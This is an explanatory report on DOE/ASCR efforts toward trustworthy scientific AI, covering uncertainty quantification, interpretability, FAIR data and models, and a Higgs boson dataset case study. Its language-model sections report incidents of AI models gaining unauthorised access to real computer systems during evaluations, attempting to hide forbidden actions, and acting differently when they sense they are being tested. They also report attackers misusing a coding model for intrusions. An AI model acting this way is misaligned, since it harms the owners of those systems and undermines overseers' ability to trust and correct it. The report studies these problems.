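| Surrogate | Score for noisy data, large budget | Score for clean data, small budget |
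|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| DeepONet | 0.74 | 0.49 |
| Operator inference | 0.71 | 0.35 |
| Gaussian process | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| Polynomial expansion | 0.59 | 0.83 |

The plain neural network, the standard example of a black box, ranked first of the eight for the first user. Operator inference, which fits explicit equations to the data, fell to last place for the second user, although its equations were just as readable. The score may well help someone choose a surrogate, but it doesn't measure whether people can explain it.

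An explanation is also useful in practice because it can extend to unfamiliar cases, where PI3NN can only give a warning. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) gives the example of a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, trained to predict the area of a rectangle from its sides. If no side in the training data is longer than 10, the forest can't predict an area above 100, even for a 20 by 20 rectangle. A researcher who works out that the area is one side times the other gets the correct answer of 400.

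### Foundation models and the newer work

The older methods handle one task at a time, such as predicting one voltage or one temperature, but the foundation models that ASCR has funded since 2024 must handle many tasks. It is not obvious how to give these models error bars. A model that predicts a whole flow field has millions of outputs, and PI3NN would need to compute an interval for each. It is also hard to tell which inputs are unfamiliar to a model when its training data cover many kinds of physics and each user then retrains it on other data.

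The 2024 projects seem to have published few results on this, and some of the work is still defining terms. *Defining Foundation Models for Computational Science* (2025), which ASCR partly funded through the 2024 call, argues that researchers use the term "foundation model" without an agreed meaning. Definitions are a fair place to start, since nobody can test a model's reliability without knowing which tasks it should handle. *Verification and Validation for Trustworthy Scientific Machine Learning* (2025) addresses the older question of how to check a scientific model. John Jakeman, one of the researchers behind the 2022 poster, worked on it with internal research funding from Sandia, and a co-author had National Science Foundation grants.

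Uncertainty also remains a problem in decision support. In March 2025 the department co-hosted a federal workshop on computing for high-stakes decisions. The *DECIDE Workshop Report* (2025) still lists uncertainty management and reliable AI-assisted decision support among the gaps that need investment, almost five years after ASCR funded its own projects on the subject. The recent work has broadened the question but has not so far produced a test for foundation models as clear as PI3NN's for small networks.

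### ASCR's terms and NIST's

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards institute, takes a much broader view of trust. Its AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023 is voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI, and it names seven characteristics of a trustworthy system:

| NIST characteristic | Closest match at ASCR |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | Robustness, UQ, and verification and validation |
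| Safe | No separate aim, though error bars help engineers stay within safety limits |
| Secure and resilient | Absent from the 2018 directions; a cybersecurity topic in the 2026 Genesis call |
| Accountable and transparent | Partly, through open data and models |
| Explainable and interpretable | Interpretability |
| Privacy-enhanced | Privacy-preserving training, from the 2024 call |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | None |

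Most of ASCR's original agenda fits in the first and fifth rows. Within the first row, it goes into more depth than NIST, which recommends measures of uncertainty but doesn't develop methods for them. The gaps in the other rows are mostly reasonable, since a surrogate model of a steel part, for example, doesn't make decisions that could treat people unfairly. They are harder to justify when the department applies AI to electricity or water supply, where an error can harm some people more than others.

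NIST and ASCR define some of the same terms differently. For NIST, a robust system keeps performing well in a variety of circumstances, including ones its developers didn't expect. ASCR's definition covers only small changes, so a model could meet it and still fail in a new setting. NIST also separates explainability (how a system works) from interpretability (what its output means to the user), while ASCR uses one word for both. Neither sets a threshold for how much trust is enough.

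### Looking inside language models

Language models are harder to interpret than the scientific models ASCR funds, because no established theory describes what should happen inside them when they answer a question.

For years, interpretability research mainly aimed to work out models' mechanisms in full. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at the AI company Anthropic from that goal to research that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people learn less by reading it. Another is that models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators need to find out why. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains a similar change that Google DeepMind's team had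 made a year earlier.

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one of the newer tools in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one language model to describe another model's internal activity in words, and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have carried much of the information. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool found cases where the internal activity indicated that the model was being tested, although its output didn't mention this.

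The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, so the researchers checked their findings with independent methods. Both fields need this kind of outside check.

### Error bars and guessing

For chatbots, the closest equivalent to testing error bars is measuring how often a model guesses at a factual question when it doesn't know the answer. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports this "hallucination rate" as 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort. The rate is a share of the questions a model doesn't answer correctly, not of all its answers. If a model with a rate of 59% answered 70 out of 100 questions correctly, it would give about 18 wrong answers and decline the other 12.

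Astra was second only to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in factual accuracy on the same test, so a model can answer many factual questions correctly and still be poor at indicating the limits of its knowledge. ASCR's 2018 workshop made the same distinction between a model's accuracy and knowing how large its errors are.

A guessing rate records only whether the model answered, while an interval shows how far off the answer may be. A chatbot can score well without being useful by declining every question, as can a surrogate by giving enormous intervals. A fair test therefore needs a second number, such as accuracy for the chatbot and interval width for the surrogate.

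### How far calibrated error helps with AI safety

A method is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that its 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time. Calibration arguably matters well beyond science, because anyone who relies on an AI system needs to know when to stop relying on it. Engineers could run the full simulation whenever PI3NN's score falls below 0.5, and a hospital could refer a case to a doctor when a model's confidence in a diagnosis is low. Researchers in any field can test calibration the same way, by collecting the predictions made with 90% confidence and counting how many were right.

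The test transfers to language models more easily than the methods do. PI3NN handles numerical inputs and one output at a time, while a language model receives text on any subject and may act over many steps. Good calibration on one set of questions also doesn't guarantee good calibration on another, and the flight data suggest this is true even for a simple model.

A more basic objection is that calibration has nothing to do with a model's goals. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, and the UK's AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames weak operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Calibration might help a little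 with motivated reasoning, for example if a model is too quick to conclude that a real system is part of a test. It wouldn't help with the willingness to do harm, because a model could accurately estimate its chance of breaking into a server and still break in. Training can also distort a model's stated confidence, which is less of a worry with a surrogate for heat flow.

Misuse is a separate problem because the user intends harm. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a campaign in which suspected state-sponsored attackers used Anthropic's coding tool to attempt intrusions into about thirty organisations, and the model carried out most of the work. Well-calibrated estimates of which intrusions would succeed would have made the tool more useful to the attackers.

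## Making data and models findable and reusable

To test a model's error bars, a researcher needs the model, suitable data and software that can run the model. People outside the group that built it often have none of these. ASCR sought to improve their access through its 2020 call on FAIR data and models.

Universities, companies, funding agencies and scholarly publishers proposed the FAIR principles for research data in 2016, according to the Department of Energy's *Projects will Advance Artificial Intelligence through Greater Data Access*. The principles are meant for computers as well as people, so a program should be able to find a dataset, retrieve it and interpret its contents.

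### What each principle requires

| Principle | For a dataset | For a trained model, in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Findable | A permanent identifier, such as a DOI, and a detailed description in a searchable index | A description of the model itself and, ideally, a new identifier for each version |
| Accessible | Retrieval through an open, free protocol, with a login if necessary, and a description that outlasts the data | A standard way to fetch a model by its identifier, which repositories have yet to agree on |
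| Interoperable | Shared formats and vocabularies, and links to related data | Inputs and outputs in the field's usual formats, and a link to the training data |
| Reusable | A clear licence and a detailed record of origin | A list of the software it depends on, and a record of how its developers prepared the data and trained it |

The FAIR principles allow for logins, so FAIR data need not be open. Open data can also fall short of the principles. For example, the particle physics laboratory CERN publishes datasets that anyone may download but few people could use. Chen, Huerta and colleagues (2021) point out in *A FAIR and AI-ready Higgs boson decay dataset* that these datasets are nearly 100 terabytes and require special software to read.

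A trained model is harder to share because its parameters are of little use on their own. Someone who downloads the engineers' reactor surrogate also needs its code, the right versions of several software libraries, and a note on whether coolant temperature should be entered in kelvin or degrees Celsius. They need the training data to see which conditions it covers, and the test results to see how well the model performed under those conditions.

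Two computers can get different answers from the same model. Duarte, Li and colleagues (2022) explain in *FAIR AI Models in High Energy Physics* that the order and precision of the arithmetic vary between processors and software frameworks. They therefore accept a result as reproduced if it agrees statistically over a large dataset and single predictions differ only within a stated tolerance. They also say that a model can't be FAIR unless its training data are.

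### From a one-day meeting to five projects

The Office of Science held a roundtable on data for AI on 5 June 2019, with experts from 12 of the department's laboratories and two other federal agencies. The resulting report, *Data and Models* (Fagnan, Nashed and colleagues, 2019), found that most data from the office's research never reach an AI application. Researchers had few incentives to describe their data well, and many fields had no established repository. Models were in a worse state, with hardly any standards for describing them.

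The report also describes confidential data as an obstacle to sharing models. Laboratories shared models trained on restricted data no more widely than the data themselves, because nobody knew how much a model reveals about its training data.

Fagnan and colleagues recommended three lines of work:

- benchmark datasets from science, on which AI researchers could compare their methods
- frameworks that record which model did which task on which data, and how well
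- shared services for running simulations, data analysis and AI across the department's computers

The first two became the April 2020 call, in which the DOE Office of Science emphasized the frameworks most. It observed that tools for training models were plentiful, but that researchers had no rigorous way to choose the best model for a dataset or to know which extra data would help. The hope, much more ambitious than good record-keeping, was that patterns would emerge once enough well-documented examples had accumulated.

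In August 2020, ASCR made 14 awards to five projects that were to last one to three years. The awards totaled $8.5 million, all from that year's budget (Lentz, 2021, *Public Reusable Research (PuRe) Data Resources & Data-Related Funding Opportunities*).

| Project | Lead | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| FAIR4HEP | Eliu Huerta, Illinois | FAIR data and models for high energy physics |
| FAIR Surrogate Benchmarks | Geoffrey Fox, Indiana | Standard tests for surrogate models |
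| HPC-FAIR | Chunhua Liao, Lawrence Livermore | Data and models for making supercomputer programs run better |
| ENDURABLE | Berkeley Lab | Benchmark datasets and models with searchable descriptions |
| FAIR data and interpretable AI for metamaterials | Catherine Brinson, Duke | Materials whose properties come from their internal structure |

The Indiana project, called the Surrogate Benchmark Initiative, has the closest connection to ASCR's work on uncertainty. It set out to build a public repository of surrogates with their data and code. Its research aims include estimating the surrogates' uncertainty and finding the smallest training set that gives a required accuracy.

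FAIR4HEP received $2.2 million, about a quarter of the total, according to NCSA's *DOE Awards $2.2M to Project at the Intersection of AI and High-Energy*. Illinois worked on the project with Minnesota, MIT and the University of California San Diego. The team has published work on how to make data and models FAIR in practice.

### Sixteen checks on a Higgs boson dataset

The Higgs boson most often decays into two bottom quarks, which a detector records as a jet, a cone-shaped spray of particles. Ordinary collisions produce similar jets in far greater numbers. The main clue is that particles containing bottom quarks travel a short distance before they decay, so some tracks start away from the collision, at a point called a secondary vertex.

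Chen and colleagues chose a public dataset of simulated jets from CMS, one of the detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider. It contains 3.9 million Higgs jets and 1.9 million background jets. They turned the FAIR principles into 16 checks, such as whether a search engine indexes the dataset and whether its record includes a licence.

The dataset fully passed 13 checks and partly passed three. Its formal description was sparse, some of the dataset's terms were missing from the standard physics vocabulary, and it linked to related data by web address rather than permanent identifier. The team rewrote the description without jargon and released notebooks that show how to open the files. CERN plans to keep the repository running for at least 20 years.

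Some of the marking was generous. The dataset got full marks for its record of origin, although the team acknowledged that a machine-readable account of the processing would be better. Team member Javier Duarte had also helped produce the dataset. To guard against bias, the team ran a separate self-assessment tool and asked outside FAIR experts to review the results.

The 16 checks cover identifiers, descriptions, formats, licences and access, but not whether the data are correct. This is a bigger limitation, because a dataset full of errors could pass them all.

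The record of the data's origin helps a careful user spot problems. For instance, the Higgs jets come from simulated gravitons, hypothetical particles that decay into pairs of Higgs bosons, because this process supplies more fast-moving Higgs bosons. Higgs jets also outnumber background jets by about two to one in the data, although they are rare in real collisions.

Ignoring that ratio can badly mislead users, however FAIR the dataset is. Suppose a classifier trained on this mixture gives accurate probabilities for it, and assigns a jet a 90% chance of being a Higgs jet. The odds are 9 to 1, but the mixture accounts for a factor of about 2.05, so the jet's own features contribute only 9 / 2.05 ≈ 4.4. In a sample where one jet in a thousand is a Higgs jet, the odds become 4.4 × 1/999, a chance of about 0.4%.

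### Repeating a published result

Duarte and colleagues then worked with a published classifier for these jets, a neural network that represents each jet as a graph of tracks and vertices. They built a template for packaging the model. Users specify a licence and the identifiers of the data and code, and the template creates a project with commands to download the data, train the model and test it. They also packaged the software in containers, which bundle a program with the libraries it needs.

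They retrained the network ten times from different random starting points, on a different type of processor from the original. Average accuracy was 95.45%, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points, compared with 95.50% in the original publication. It stayed between 95.4% and 95.7% when they divided the data in other ways and used three computer systems.

Another group could now repeat the result and look for weaknesses in it, which is the most direct way FAIR contributes to trust. The test was fairly easy, though, because Duarte had also worked on the original classifier. An attempt by someone uninvolved in that work would be better evidence that the documentation is complete.

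Converting the trained model between three software frameworks left its accuracy on 1.8 million test jets at 97.507%. When the team ran one of the frameworks in a container, accuracy rose to 97.569%, which is about 1,100 more correct answers. The difference hardly matters for physics, but it shows why the team asks for agreement within a tolerance.

As with the reactor surrogate, a stable average can hide changes in individual predictions. The team had a measure for this, called fidelity, which compares the scores that two models give to the same *N* jets:

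F = 1 − (1/N) Σ |ŷᵢ⁽¹⁾ − ŷᵢ⁽²⁾|

Duarte and colleagues measured fidelity for versions of the network with fewer inputs. One version had a third as many parameters as the original, but its AUC (the chance that it ranks a random Higgs jet above a random background jet) was 98.87%, only slightly below the original's 99.02%. Its fidelity was 96.9%, so the average jet's score moved by about three percentage points. They do not report fidelity between the ten retrained copies, which would have been a better test of robustness in ASCR's sense.

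### When two explanations disagree

The network receives 30 measurements for each track and 14 for each secondary vertex. To find out which matter, the team first set each measurement to zero in turn and recorded how far the AUC fell. They then tried layerwise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the network and divides credit for a prediction among the inputs.

The two methods mostly agreed, and the results made physical sense. Vertices were more important for recognising Higgs jets, as expected from the long lifetime of bottom quarks.

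But the two methods disagreed about two measurements of a vertex's energy and momentum relative to the jet. Setting either to zero greatly reduced the model's performance, yet relevance propagation gave both low scores. Both are closely correlated with a third measurement, the vertex's own momentum, and relevance propagation gave most of the credit to that one.

Both methods ranked track quality, a code for how well the detector's software reconstructed a track, as important, although its values are distributed almost identically in Higgs and background jets. When the team retrained the network without track quality, the two vertex measurements and 14 other inputs that had seemed unimportant, the AUC was practically unchanged at 99.00%.

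Both explanation methods had described how one trained network used its inputs rather than which inputs the task requires. A physicist who took the first ranking as a finding about Higgs bosons would have been wrong about track quality. Although the two methods agreed, retraining exposed the mistake. Other researchers can repeat this check by retraining only if they have the data, code and settings, so the FAIR principles help interpretability indirectly.

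*Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds another objection to such rankings, that they identify important inputs without showing how a network combines them.

### The American Science Cloud

The 2020 call did not include the roundtable's third recommendation, shared services. The American Science Cloud is close to what the participants described. It started in October 2025 and is meant to combine computing and data from the department's 17 national laboratories and 28 user facilities, according to Berkeley Lab's *How the Genesis Mission's American Science Cloud Advances Innovation* (2026). A partner consortium, ModCon, develops models, tools and data standards for it.

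The main standard is a set of "cards", structured descriptions that people and software can read. In the Department of Energy's *Transformational AI and Data*, ModCon recommends a data card for every Genesis dataset, including unpublished ones. Its model cards cover training data, evaluation, origin, computing environment, licence and known limitations, which is most of what the new user of the reactor surrogate would need.

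The data card's required fields in *ModCon Metadata and Datacards* (McSpadden, 2026) include data quality, access restrictions, privacy status, known biases and whether anyone may train AI on the data. The licence, source datasets and details of any simulation are optional. The template marks such fields "if applicable", so the producers of a dataset like the Higgs dataset should arguably mention the gravitons, though that depends on how strictly people read the phrase.

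The card records a dataset's origin by linking it to other data, software and models through labelled relationships such as "is derived from" or "trained on". This meets the record-keeping part of what ASCR wanted from its frameworks in 2020, but it doesn't resolve the call's harder questions, such as which model suits a given dataset. Laura Biven, the department's contact for the 2019 roundtable, co-wrote the technical report on the cards.

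Validation is weaker because, like the 16 checks on the Higgs dataset, it tests the description and not the data. Software can check that a card has the fields a formal schema requires and that each field holds the right type of data, but a card with a wrong figure for measurement error would pass.

There is no common threshold for calling data "AI-ready". American Science Cloud's *Webinar Q&A* defines such data as cleaned, validated and machine-readable, with enough description for training, and leaves the details to each field. The Department of Energy's *ModCon Townhall* (2026) defines them more practically, as data that a model can load and that come with some further description. McSpadden argues that there is "no universal AI-ready standard", because data can only be ready for a particular use. That is reasonable, since data good enough to train a classifier may be useless for estimating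 rare events, but it means users can learn little about quality from the label alone.

Enforcement is also light. *AI as a National Instrument for Science, Energy, and Security* (Grisham, 2026) describes a plan in which each scientific field remains responsible for curating its own data, and "data contracts" set the terms for joining the platform. Only "elite" published datasets get the fullest documentation, a datasheet on their limitations and intended uses. *From Repositories to Infrastructure* (Kuchar, 2026) describes a related voluntary standard for the department's data repositories. It has three levels, and only the highest covers the data's origin and integrity.

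Much of this was still new in 2026. In May, only the department's laboratories could log in to the American Science Cloud (Childers, 2026, *Intro to AmSC for HEP*). Its *Data Catalog*, which is meant to enforce a minimal set of fields, was open only to early users, and support for cards was due in September. In June, McSpadden said the current phase was to write cards for existing datasets, using papers and people's memories, and to test whether the cards are useful.

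Recording the information when scientists produce the data would be more reliable. A nuclear physics project led by Berkeley Lab plans to label data and capture their descriptions in real time. The Department of Energy's *Contribute to a FAIR, Machine-Actionable Web of Science* also recommends starting a card when a dataset is created, and offers an AI tool that fills in the template from the files and any existing documentation. Such a tool can probably describe a file's structure well. But if nobody recorded that a detector was out of calibration when the data were taken, the card would omit this and still pass the schema check.
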